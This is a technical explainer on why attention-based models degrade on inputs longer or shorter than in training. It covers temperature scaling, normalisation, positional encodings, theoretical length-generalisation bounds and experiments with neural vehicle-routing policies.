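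### How much sharpening is right?

Researchers have also proposed rules other than logarithmic scaling. Theories that treat logits as random draws from a normal distribution give a factor that grows with the square root of log n. YaRN, a method for extending a language model's context window, applies a logarithmic factor to both the queries and the keys, so the logits grow with the square of log n. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) explain that these rules differ because the right factor depends on how many other logits lie close to the top one.

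Let N(t) be the number of items whose logits lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself. Hayase and Karakida define a critical multiplier

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

and prove, for growing inputs, that a multiplier far below Λ leaves the top items with nearly equal weights, while one far above it puts almost all the weight on a single item. Take 1,024 items, with one leading all the others by 5.69. The critical multiplier is log 1,024 / 5.69, or about 1.2. If ten of those competitors lie only 0.1 below the top, it becomes log 11 / 0.1, or about 24. The number of items is the same in both cases.

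If the gap between the top item and the rest stays fixed as n grows, Λ grows with log n, which gives the logarithmic rule. If the logits are normally distributed, the highest of n draws moves further from the average as n increases, so the top item's lead grows somewhat without rescaling, and a factor that grows with the square root of log n is enough.

Tests on trained models haven't identified a single best rule either. Qwen-7B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, has a built-in multiplier of roughly log n / log n_train for inputs longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. Hayase and Karakida replaced it with other powers of log n and measured how well the model predicted books and mathematical text beyond that length. Powers between 2 and 2.5 worked best. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers on a different small model, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best.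 These results come from different measurements on different models, so they needn't agree, but neither favours the plain logarithm, which is a power of 1.

Qwen-7B is a released model that clearly uses length-dependent scaling. Meta's Llama 4 is another, although the details are less certain. The blog post *LLaMA 4 SSMax* quotes Meta's announcement that the model uses "inference time temperature scaling of attention" to handle longer inputs. The post equates this with Scalable-Softmax, but the quoted sentence gives no formula. Llama Stack's *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify*, an update to software for running Llama models, includes a switch for a temperature adjustment at inference time. Developers of closed commercial models mostly don't publish such details, so outsiders can't tell whether those models scale their attention.

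Sharpening attention doesn't always help. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) tested Llama2-7B on science questions, with worked examples in the prompt. When more of the examples had wrong labels, the best attention temperature was higher, meaning that flatter attention gave better answers. This is likely because averaging over many examples cancels some of the errors, while sharp attention may put most of its weight on a mislabeled one.

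Using the same lower attention temperature at every input length can also postpone dispersion considerably. *Learning to Focus* (2025) proposes setting this temperature in advance or learning it in training, and reports better results than a standard transformer as the context grows. In the Gemma example, halving the temperature would double the effective spread from 5.69 to 11.38. The largest possible weight would then fall to one half at about 88,000 items instead of 297. However, a network trained at the lower temperature might learn smaller logits and lose some of this gain.

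### Adjusting each head by its own flatness

Log-size scaling applies the same factor whether a head's attention weights are sharp or flat. Veličković and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature, which uses entropy to measure how flat the weights are. Entropy is zero when one item has all the weight and highest when all items share it equally. They collected inputs on which the max-retrieval network had not given the right item the top logit, found the temperature that gave the right item the most weight for each input, and fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy. The method never raises the temperature, and it doesn't change the network's trained parameters.

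Rescaling raised accuracy in max retrieval from 70.1% to 72.5% at 512 items, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains were statistically significant but small. The network's accuracy was 45 percentage points lower at 1,024 items than at 16, and rescaling recovered about 4 of those points.

Adaptive temperature was harder to transfer to a full language model. Veličković and colleagues tested it in Gemma 2B on thirty tasks in which the model carries out an algorithm, such as sorting a list. Adding the curve from max retrieval to the trained model didn't work, because one number often takes up several tokens and a head that focuses on a single token misses the rest. The curve helped on nearly all the tasks when they also used it while fine-tuning the model. They describe adaptive temperature as an ad hoc method to which their theorem still applies.

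### When the wrong item has the top logit

Multiplying the logits by a positive number never changes their order. If a wrong item is on top, sharpening moves the weight towards the wrong item. Suppose that 1,024 items include a wrong one with a logit of 5.69 and the right one with a logit of 5.19, while the rest have a logit of 0:

| Multiplier | Weight on the right item | Weight on the wrong item |
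|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

When the right item has the second-highest score, mild sharpening still increases its weight, because weight moves from the lower-scoring items to the top two. Adaptive temperature can therefore improve the result even in this case. But the top-scoring wrong item has more weight than the right one at every multiplier, and strong sharpening reduces the right item's weight to almost zero.

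Veličković and colleagues argue against setting the temperature to zero, which would put all the weight on the top item, because that item may be the wrong one. A network can only make its attention sharp by growing its weight matrices, and large weights encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the highest logit in larger sets. The small gains from adaptive temperature fit this explanation, since a network that ranked the items correctly should have benefited much more. They don't prove it, because the temperature curve was only a rough fit. The experiment by Mudarisov and colleagues also fits this explanation. Added background pushed the supporting fact further down the ranking, and rescaling the logits can't move it back up.

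Sharper weights also do not guarantee better choices by a whole model, because the attention a language model gives an option does not reliably predict whether the model will choose it. Researchers have therefore also tested log-size scaling directly on the decisions of routing policies.

### Restoring the size of the output

Another remedy leaves the attention weights flat and enlarges the output. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token *missing* from the list. A network can solve this task with completely flat attention if each token in the list lowers its own score. But the attention step averages these contributions, so in a list of s tokens each contribution is scaled by 1/s. Zsámboki and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a one-layer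 network that solves the task at lengths 1 and 2 also solves it at every greater length, but its margin may shrink in proportion to 1/s.

The proposed remedy is post-norm, which rescales a vector to a standard size after the attention step. Suppose there are nine possible tokens and each token in the list contributes −1 to its own score. Averaging gives each listed token a score of −0.5 in a list of two and −0.125 in a list of eight, a fourfold drop in size. If the network then divides the whole vector by its root mean square, the scores become −2.12 and −1.06, which is only a twofold drop.

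In experiments, networks with some form of post-norm could handle lists longer than those they were trained on, as long as the training lists held three or more tokens. Zsámboki and colleagues also trained 100 networks on max retrieval, again with 5 to 16 items. Those that normalised the attention output reached high accuracy more consistently, and their advantage grew with the number of items. Post-norm also helped on a task with nested brackets. Of two simpler languages of 0s and 1s, it helped on only one, when networks trained on lengths up to 100 were tested on lengths up to 460.

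Post-norm rescales the blend without changing its proportions, so if the right item makes up 2% of the output before rescaling, it still makes up 2% afterwards. This works well when the other items contribute nothing or cancel each other out, because only useful signal remains. Chiang and Cholak showed that normalisation can keep a network's confidence high at any length, but only without the small constant that software normally adds to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant, the network's loss still grew as the strings got longer.

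The original transformer normalised after each step (post-norm). This made early training unstable, so many later designs moved the normalisation before the attention step. Returning to post-norm may bring the instability back.

### Replacing softmax

The lemma depends on softmax giving every item a positive weight. Sparse alternatives give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them takes no weight from the rest. In sparsemax, for example, an item that scores at least 1 higher than every other item gets all the weight, whatever n is. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* combines a related function with a learned temperature. It reports success on some artificial tasks at up to 1,000 times the training length, and better language modelling results than softmax and Scalable-Softmax. A sparse function still relies on the scores to rank items correctly,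 though, and an item wrongly given zero weight contributes nothing.

Unnormalised attention does not require the weights to sum to one. Sigmoid attention, for example, turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other items, so a new item does not dilute the old ones. Veličković and colleagues note that this makes it much harder for a network to rank items against each other, which a policy must do to choose. The total of the weights can also grow with n, so a larger input may produce a larger output vector than the later layers received in training.

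## What else inside the network changes with input length?

Input length changes what a network passes to its later layers even when its attention is completely flat and can't disperse any further. Flat attention averages the items, and an average of 1,024 items varies less across inputs than an average of 16. In language models, a longer input also brings positions and distances between tokens that never occurred in training.

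### Averages of more items vary less

Suppose that each of n items contributes a value drawn independently from a distribution with variance s². The variances of independent values add up, so the sum has variance n·s². The mean is the sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

$$\text{Var(sum)} = n s^2, \qquad \text{Var(mean)} = \frac{n s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

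The standard deviation of the mean is therefore s/√n. Going from 16 to 1,024 items multiplies n by 64 and cuts this standard deviation eightfold, from 0.25s to about 0.03s.

Later layers learn from the range of values they receive in training. Suppose s = 1, the values average zero, and a later layer has learned to react when the mean over an input's items exceeds 0.3. If that mean is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds 0.3 for about 12% of inputs with 16 items and for practically none with 1,024.

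The mismatch also arises when the input shrinks. If customers are placed uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 1, their average position along one side has a standard deviation of 0.029 for 100 customers and 0.065 for 20. Kool and colleagues' router averages learned vectors, which aren't independent, rather than raw coordinates. Still, if it is trained on 100 customers and used on 20, its averages will probably vary more than they did in training.

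Attention weights are usually unequal. With fixed weights $a_i$, the variance of the blend is $s^2 \sum a_i^2$, which equals $s^2$ when one item has all the weight and $s^2/n$ when all items share it equally. The output therefore varies less as attention disperses.

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) give a proof that the output variance of a single attention step with a fixed query tends to zero as the input grows. They assume that the tokens are drawn independently from a finite vocabulary and that their values average zero. One step of the proof, which removes the terms for pairs of tokens, doesn't hold in general, but the law of large numbers leads to the same result. As the input gets longer, each vocabulary token's share of it approaches a constant, so the output, a weighted average of the tokens' values, approaches a fixed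 vector. Two long random inputs then produce almost the same output.

Real text breaks the independence assumption, so Li and colleagues also measured Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. They took one component of the first layer's attention output and computed its standard deviation over 100 inputs of equal length. For random tokens without position signals, the standard deviation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It also fell clearly for random tokens with position signals and for ordinary sentences. The sentences were typical of the model's training data, so falling variance isn't in itself a size error. A model trained on many lengths can learn to use the weaker signal, but it hasn't been trained on the even weaker signals that occur at longer lengths than those in its training data.

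### Layer normalisation after attention

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's components from each one, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Li and colleagues tested whether adding it directly after the attention step improves accuracy on long inputs. They used a network with one attention head and no other normalisation, trained it on inputs of up to 16 items, and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

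One task was max retrieval, as in the experiment by Veličković and colleagues. The other was dictionary lookup, in which each item pairs one of 16,384 keys with one of 64 values, and no key appears twice. The network receives one of the keys and has to output its value. The order of the items doesn't matter in either task, so position signals play no part.

| Items | Max retrieval, plain | Max retrieval, normalised | Lookup, plain | Lookup, normalised |
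|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Normalisation helped only a little. At 1,024 items it recovered 3 of the 22 percentage points lost in max retrieval and 4 of the 32 lost in lookup. This effect was much smaller than the difference between two versions of the same experiment. With the same architecture and training settings, the plain network scored 53.8% at 1,024 items in Veličković and colleagues' version and 78.0% in Li and colleagues' version.

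Longer training inputs helped far more. When Li and colleagues trained on up to 256 items, the plain network's lookup accuracy at 16,384 items rose from 17.8% to 77.8%, and normalisation raised it further to 82.6%. Adaptive temperature added about 3 points in max retrieval at 1,024 items, with or without normalisation, but almost nothing in lookup.

Normalisation helps only partly because it restores the overall size of the vector but not necessarily the differences between inputs. In the table below, the first two components hold the part specific to one input, which shrinks eightfold between 16 and 1,024 items. The second row also adds a fixed vector, (1, 1, −1, −1), that is the same for every input. The table omits the learned scale and shift.

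| Case | Output at 16 items | Normalised | Output at 1,024 items | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed part | (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |
| With fixed part | (1.4, 0.6, −1, −1) | (1.35, 0.58, −0.96, −0.96) | (1.05, 0.95, −1, −1) | (1.05, 0.95, −1.00, −1.00) |

Normalisation fully corrects the output only when there is no fixed part. A fixed part determines the scale, and the difference between the first two components still falls from 0.77 to 0.10. Li and colleagues observed the same pattern in their trained networks. Normalisation kept the overall spread of the vector steadier, but each component still varied less and less from one input to another.

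Normalisation also can't recover detail that averaging has removed. The items (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do two copies of (0.5, 0.5), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

### Sum, mean and maximum

A designer can pool items in other ways, but each summary changes with n. For independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Summary | 16 items | 1,024 items |
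|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the mean | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 4 | 32 |
| Average of the maximum | 1.77 | 3.25 |

The sum drifts even further if the values don't average zero. With an average of 1, it grows from about 16 to about 1,024. But the sum retains information about the number of items that the mean and the maximum lose. Duplicating every item in a list doubles the sum and leaves the other two unchanged. If the network also receives n as input, the sum and the mean contain the same information and differ only in scale.

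The maximum preserves one unusual item better than the mean does. A single 5 among zeros gives a maximum of 5 for any number of items, while the mean falls from 0.31 at 16 items to 0.005 at 1,024. Random variation limits this advantage, because the highest ordinary value also rises with n, as it did for the fixed-noise chooser.

The best summary depends on which information the policy requires. For a delivery vehicle, the total demand is a sum, the typical distance between stops is a mean, and the distance to the farthest customer is a maximum. A network could compute all three, but its later layers would still have to handle quantities that change with n in different ways.

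### Positions that training never reached

Attention without position signals gives the same output for any order of the items. This suits a delivery router, because its customers have no order, but a language model needs position signals because word order affects meaning.

Absolute encodings assign each position a vector, which the network adds to the token's vector. In the learned version, these vectors are rows of a table adjusted during training. If no training input exceeds 1,000 tokens, row 1,001 still holds its initial random numbers. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) describes this problem. The network then adds those random numbers to the token at that position. The original transformer's sine and cosine waves provide a vector for every position, but the later layers never learned to use those beyond the training length.

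Relative encodings make the logit depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Rotary encodings, which many large open models use, group the components of each query and key into pairs and treat every pair as an arrow. They rotate the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(α) is a rotation by angle α and θ is the angle per position, then for a query q at position i and a key k at position j,

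$$\big(R(i\theta)\,q\big) \cdot \big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q \cdot R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k$$

Only the distance j − i remains. Tokens at positions 905 and 907 therefore interact exactly as they would at positions 5 and 7, so a new position does not cause a problem by itself.

Distances between tokens that never occurred in training can still cause errors. Rotary encodings rotate pairs of vector components as position increases, and some pairs rotate more slowly than others. A slow pair might turn by 0.0001 radians per position, so two tokens in a training input of 1,000 tokens never differ by more than 0.1 radians. In an input of 10,000 tokens, they can differ by 1 radian, which is far outside the training range, so the network may handle it badly.

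Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study one attention head that uses position alone. They prove that a relative encoding carries over to new positions when the head always has to look back the same distance, as in "attend to the previous token", provided the encoding can represent that distance. The encoding can't carry over when the distance grows with the input, as it does in copying, where a text of 50 tokens requires looking back 50 places. The proof assumes that the head has a single preferred distance.

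A single ALiBi head that uses only position, not content, fails even at attending to the previous token. Its logits form a straight line across the positions, so the highest is at one end. Han and colleagues' theory correctly separated success from failure in 2,625 measurements of trained single-head models. They stress that the theory leaves out content. A head that finds its target by matching words can succeed where position alone fails. The theory also doesn't cover tasks such as addition and sorting.

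### Random positions and no positions

One way to avoid untrained positions is to use larger position numbers in training without lengthening the inputs. Ruoss and colleagues proposed randomised positions in 2023. A training input of four tokens might carry the positions 3, 41, 90 and 512 instead of 1 to 4, so the network learns that only the order matters. PoSE, a related method described in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025), cuts each training input into chunks and gives each chunk consecutive positions from a random starting point. Short inputs then include the large distances between positions that occur in long ones. Neither method adds competing tokens, so neither changes dispersion or vanishing variance.

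Position coupling goes further by giving the same position number to tokens that belong together. When a network has to reverse a string, for example, each output token shares its number with the input token it repeats, so the distance between their positions is zero at every length. This has greatly improved length generalisation on addition tasks, but it requires knowing in advance which tokens correspond.

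The simplest option is to remove the encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared encodings in 2023, and Han and colleagues report that models without any encoding were competitive. This is possible because most language models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head at position i spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a weight of 1/i, and later layers can compute the position from that weight. This signal weakens with length. The weights at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by 0.000001.

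### Tasks that one procedure solves at every length

Later theory links success without encodings to the kind of task. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider an idealised learner that sees the correct output for every input up to length n/2. From the transformers that reproduce all these outputs and accept inputs up to length n, it picks one with the lowest or nearly the lowest complexity. Complexity here includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.

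Their theorem covers tasks that a single transformer-like procedure can solve at every length. The procedure may use position in only two ways: through vectors that repeat after a fixed number of positions, and through effects that depend on distance and disappear beyond a fixed range. For these tasks, once n exceeds some length, the learner's choice is always right on all inputs up to length n. This is because limited complexity leaves only finitely many procedures to consider, and each wrong one eventually fails on an input short enough to be given to the learner.

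To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Deciding whether A or B occurs more often takes two counts, one comparison and no position signals. The same holds for checking whether brackets are balanced. Copying a string without repeated symbols also qualifies, because the network can find the current symbol earlier in the text and output the one that followed it.

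No such program exists for parity (deciding whether the number of As is odd or even), for adding long numbers, or for copying strings with repeats. In the procedures that the theorem allows, the amount of information about the first half of the input that can be used in processing the second grows only like log N, where N is the length of each half. Checking whether two halves of 1,000 binary symbols each are identical takes about 1,000 bits, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

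Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. They studied 17 artificial languages, found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other 4. The networks generalised on all 13 languages with programs and on none of the other 4. Each input started at a random position, which also trained the position vectors beyond 50, so untrained position vectors can't explain the failures. However, they chose the training settings partly by accuracy up to length 100, so only the results from 101 to 150 are an independent test.

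The guarantee covers models with learned absolute position encodings and models without position encodings, but not models with rotary ones. It also assumes log-size scaling, which most language models don't use, and a learner that fits every short input perfectly, which real training doesn't produce. The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be before the guarantee applies. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) adds that C-RASP assumes a fixed, finite set of symbols, so tasks whose longer inputs introduce new symbols need an extended version of the theory.

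For any given input length, transformers can often represent a task that has no C-RASP program, but longer inputs require a larger model or larger weights, according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025). If training favours simple solutions, the network is unlikely to find one that keeps working as inputs get longer. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche and Jiang (2026) describe the evidence for the link between C-RASP and length generalisation as strong, but they also discuss experiments that seem to contradict it and propose a narrower version of the hypothesis to account for them.

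### How long must training inputs be?

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on the necessary training length, using an argument it calls simulation. Suppose two networks give the same outputs on all short inputs. If both process some short input almost the same way as a long one, their outputs on the long one must also be nearly the same. For a network that averages, a text with 20 As and 10 Bs can stand in for one with 6,000 As and 3,000 Bs, because averaging discards the number of items.

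For networks with one layer and limited numerical precision, the sufficient training length is at most a constant times the larger of

$$2^{p/\gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L^2 \Delta^7 |\Sigma|^6 \tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different logits, L a measure of the weights' size, Δ the number of positions after which the position vectors repeat, |Σ| the number of symbols, τ the range of the local position effects, and ε the allowed error. Halving the error quadruples the second term, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. For a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, the factor |Σ|⁶ alone is about 10²⁷, so developers can't use the formula to decide how long a language model's training texts should be, but it does indicate which properties of a task call for longer texts.

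For a class of two-layer networks, Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound that grows exponentially with the size of some first-layer weights. They leave the question open for deeper networks. In small experiments, the error rose with test length and then levelled off, and this plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer. These tasks depended on proportions or averages, so the results may not apply to tasks where each added item is a new competing option.

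*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no formula of this kind can exist for transformers in general, even those with two layers, if the network doesn't round numbers inside its attention steps. The proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns. For any such equation, the paper constructs a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. This program differs from one that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution, and then only on strings long enough to encode it. A computable limit on the necessary training length would therefore also tell us how far to search for solutions, which would let an algorithm decide whether any such equation has one. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

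If the network does round inside attention, a bound exists, but it can grow exponentially with the network's precision, width and depth. Yang and colleagues give the example of a task where the network must accept a string only if it contains at least $2^p$ As, where p is the precision in bits. With p = 10, a network that rejects everything is right on every string shorter than 1,024. These results are compatible with the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues, which assumes that small changes in a layer's input cause only limited changes in its output. The C-RASP programs seem to need layers whose output can change abruptly.

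All these bounds describe worst cases with perfect data up to some length. The theorem by Henry and colleagues, which also assumes rounding inside attention, accounts for the number of training examples as well. In their error bound, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the probability that at least C of K random events occur. Here K is the maximum training length, and each event has probability 1/s for a vocabulary of s symbols. With s = 2 and C = 10, this probability is 0.001 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20. Increasing the maximum training length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the required number of examples about 600-fold, while increasing it from 20 to 40 cuts the number by less than half.

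Their experiments supported this, as fewer but longer examples could work much better for the same total number of training tokens. Yang and colleagues cite an older result that fits this too. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that had trained on adding 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, while those trained on 30 digits generalised to 60.

### Answers that depend on a few tokens

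Golowich and colleagues prove a guarantee for average error, rather than for perfect accuracy on every input, when each answer depends on a small, fixed number k of tokens and the rest of the input is random background. Looking up one named product's price in a catalogue is roughly such a task. Their idealised model scores each set of k tokens as a unit, using only relative positions. It considers only sets that lie within a fixed distance, which must be at most a quarter of the training length. They show that the guarantee can fail if any of the main assumptions is dropped, although position coupling can replace the limit on distance.

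The guarantee is exact only if the model class contains a perfect solution. Otherwise, if the relevant tokens are equally likely to appear anywhere in the input, the bound on the error is L²·L̄³·δ, where L is the training length, L̄ is the test length and δ is the error of the best available solution. For training at 100 tokens and testing at 1,000, the bound is 10¹³·δ, which is useful only if δ is below about 10⁻¹³.

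In experiments on several artificial tasks, Golowich and colleagues found that networks generalised better to longer inputs when the answer depended on fewer tokens. Policies that look something up should therefore generalise better than policies that compare options. A policy that chooses the best of N similar candidates has to consider every candidate, so the number of relevant tokens grows with N and the theorem no longer applies.

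## What happens when a routing policy meets more or fewer stops than it was trained on?

A delivery router has to compare every stop it could visit next, so the guarantees for answers that depend on only a few tokens don't cover it. Lassoued and colleagues compared their routers with native models at 20, 50 and 100 customers, measured what changes inside the policy at an unfamiliar size, and tested seven modifications of the network.

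### Building a route

A solution to the capacitated problem is a sequence of stops in which the depot, numbered 0, appears whenever the vehicle refills. With six customers, one solution is 0, 3, 5, 2, 0, 4, 1, 6, 0. The policy picks these numbers one at a time, and the mask rules out customers that the vehicle can't serve. With a capacity of 30 units and demands from 1 to 9, a full load serves about six customers.

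The policies were trained with reinforcement learning, which needs no examples of optimal routes. For each training problem, the policy sampled a route, and the training program compared its length with that of a route from a frozen copy of the best policy so far. If the sampled route was shorter, the program made the choices in it more probable. In the tests, each policy always chose the most probable next stop.

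### Gaps in both directions

The table gives the average route length for each pair of sizes, with the gap to the native model in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on 20 | Tested on 50 | Tested on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers | 6.480 | 13.692 (2.18%) | 25.408 (5.23%) |
| 50 customers | 6.649 (2.61%) | 13.400 | 24.277 (0.55%) |
| 100 customers | 6.984 (7.77%) | 13.611 (1.58%) | 24.145 |

The gap grows with the difference between the training and test sizes, and for every pair of sizes it is larger for downscaling than for upscaling. The percentages could exaggerate this difference, because the same detour is a larger share of a short route. Total waste is in fact larger for upscaling: the policy trained on 20 customers wastes 1.26 units of length on a 100-customer problem, while the one trained on 100 wastes 0.50 on a 20-customer problem. But downscaling still wastes more per customer,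 at 0.025 units compared with 0.013 for upscaling.

### Closer stops and more trips

Lassoued and colleagues first measured how the problems differ by size. The average demand per customer and the average distance from the depot to a customer (0.52) were the same at every size. But the average distance from a customer to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.124 with 20 customers to 0.075 with 50 and 0.052 with 100. This is expected because, for n random points in a unit square, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 1/(2√n), or slightly more because points near the edge have neighbours on fewer sides. The total demand also grew from 3.3 full loads with 20 customers to 16.7 with 100, so the vehicle had to return to the depot far more often.

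A trip to the depot is about ten times as long as a hop to the nearest neighbour when there are 100 customers, but only about four times as long when there are 20. A policy that learned with 100 customers when to refill and when to visit one more nearby customer first may therefore choose badly with 20. Rescaling the map can't fix this, because it changes both distances by the same factor.

### A less decisive policy

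The second measurement was the entropy of the policy's probabilities for the next stop, which is higher when the choice is more uncertain. On 100-customer problems, the policy trained on 20 customers had about twice the entropy of the one trained on 100 throughout the route. On 20-customer problems the order was reversed, and the policy trained on 100 had the highest entropy.

Lassoued and colleagues call this attention dispersion, but they measured the final probabilities, not the attention weights. Dispersion is a plausible cause when the policy faces more customers than in training, but it can't be the direct cause when there are fewer, because a softmax over fewer items is sharper if the logits stay the same. It is safer to conclude that a policy usually separates good stops from poor ones less clearly at an unfamiliar size. One exception is that on 50-customer problems, the policy trained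 on 100 was slightly more certain than the policy trained on 50, yet its routes were longer.

### A summary that barely changes

The third measurement was of the summary that the decoder uses at every stop, which is an average of the customers' learned vectors. Summaries of different 100-customer problems were much more alike than those of 20-customer problems. The variance between problems fell from about 0.0014 at 20 customers to between 0.0003 and 0.0004 at 100. If the vectors were independent, the variance would fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of customers, and reach 0.00028. The vectors therefore behave almost as if they were independent.

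This probably explains much of the asymmetry between the two directions. A policy trained on 100 customers has received only summaries from the tight cluster, and most summaries of 20-customer problems lie far outside it. A policy trained on small problems has received widely spread summaries, so switching to ones that vary little is likely to be an easier change. The main difficulty in downscaling is that the decoder never learned to use summaries like those of small problems. Lost information can't be the main problem, because these summaries carry more information than those of large problems.

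### What each modification changed

The seven modifications act on the attention scores, the encoder or the summary. Lassoued and colleagues measured how many percentage points each one took off the gap. A minus sign means that the gap grew:

| Modification | 20→50 | 20→100 | 50→100 | 50→20 | 100→20 | 100→50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-size scaling | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
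| Learned scaling | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| GraphSAGE encoder | 1.43 | 3.07 | 1.84 | −2.07 | −5.42 | −1.78 |
| Set Transformer encoder | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.15 | −0.31 | −1.08 | 0.54 |
| Weighted-average summary | 0.16 | −0.41 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Set2Set summary | −0.36 | −0.60 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| GRU summary | −0.28 | −0.93 | −0.19 | −1.16 | −0.08 | 0.27 |

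The paper gives one figure for each case and no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

Log-size scaling needs no retraining. For a policy trained on 20 customers and used on 100, it multiplies the attention logits by log 100 / log 20, or about 1.54. This cut the average route length from 25.408 to 25.068, the best result of any modification for this pair of sizes. Since rescaling can't change the order of the final scores, the gain must come from the earlier attention steps. For a policy trained on 100 customers and used on 20, the factor is 0.65, which softens the attention, and the gap shrank by only 0.24 points.

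Learned scaling replaces the logarithm with a small network that computes the factor from the number of customers. Training at one size gives this network only one number to learn from, so its gains across sizes were small. Lassoued and colleagues therefore also trained policies on two sizes in turn, for 75 rounds each. After training on 20 and then 50 customers, the standard router had a gap of 3.73% at 100 customers, and learned scaling reduced it to 2.18%. After training on 100 and then 50, the gap at 20 customers was 5.65% for the standard router and 6.17% with learned scaling. But training on two sizes seems to have worked less well than training on 50 customers for all 150 rounds, which gave gaps of only 0.55% at 100 customers and 2.61% at 20, if the comparison uses the same native models.

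The GraphSAGE encoder, which gives every other customer equal weight, gained the most from upscaling and lost the most from downscaling. Its native models were weaker, so even after a gain of 3.07 points its routes were longer than the standard router's. Its gap reached about 13% when a model trained on 100 customers was tested on 20. Lassoued and colleagues suggest that a small problem has too few customers for an encoder that has learned to average over many.

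The Set Transformer passes all information between customers through 16 learned summary vectors, regardless of the number of customers. When trained and tested on the same number of customers, it did about as well as the standard router, so its gains on larger problems reflected shorter routes. The average route length fell to 25.258 for the model trained on 20 customers and tested on 100. Like the standard router, it did worse when trained on 100 customers and tested on 20.

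The other three modifications replace the plain average in the decoder. In the weighted average, a small network scores each customer, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Set2Set makes three attention passes over the customers and adjusts its query after each one. When routers trained on 100 customers were tested on 20, the average route length fell from 6.984 with the plain average to about 6.91 with the weighted average and about 6.93 with Set2Set. But when the scoring network had only a single linear layer, the gap in this test was 1.30 points larger than the standard router's.

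The third summary, a GRU, reads the customers one after another, so its result depends on their order, which is arbitrary. It gave the shortest routes when trained and tested on 100 customers, at 24.030, and a developer looking only at results for the training size would have chosen it, but it made five of the six gaps worse.

### Why one repair isn't enough

Log-size scaling comes closest to helping in both directions, narrowing the gap in five of the six cases. But it corrects only the sharpness of attention. When a policy trained on 100 customers receives 20, changing the sharpness does little to correct a summary unlike any in training. A learned summary helps there, but it has less to correct in a policy trained on 20 customers, where plain averages still differ from problem to problem. The learned summary's weights also come from a softmax, which can flatten as the number of customers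 grows. The encoder changes have a more basic problem, because what the network learns to do with an average over 100 customers may not work for an average over 20. Lassoued and colleagues didn't test log-size scaling and a learned summary in the same model.

Instead, they built a selector that keeps all the trained models and chooses one for each problem size. For every design and training size, it fits a quadratic curve through the average route lengths at 20, 50 and 100 customers, then uses the design with the shortest predicted route at the new size. On new problems with 20, 50 or 100 customers, the selector's routes were shorter than the standard router's for all nine pairs of training and test sizes. With 35, 75 or 200 customers, they were shorter for eight of the nine pairs and 0.03% longer for the other. The largest saving was 3.2%, when policies trained on 20 customers were tested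 on 200 and the average route fell from 50.04 to 48.43.

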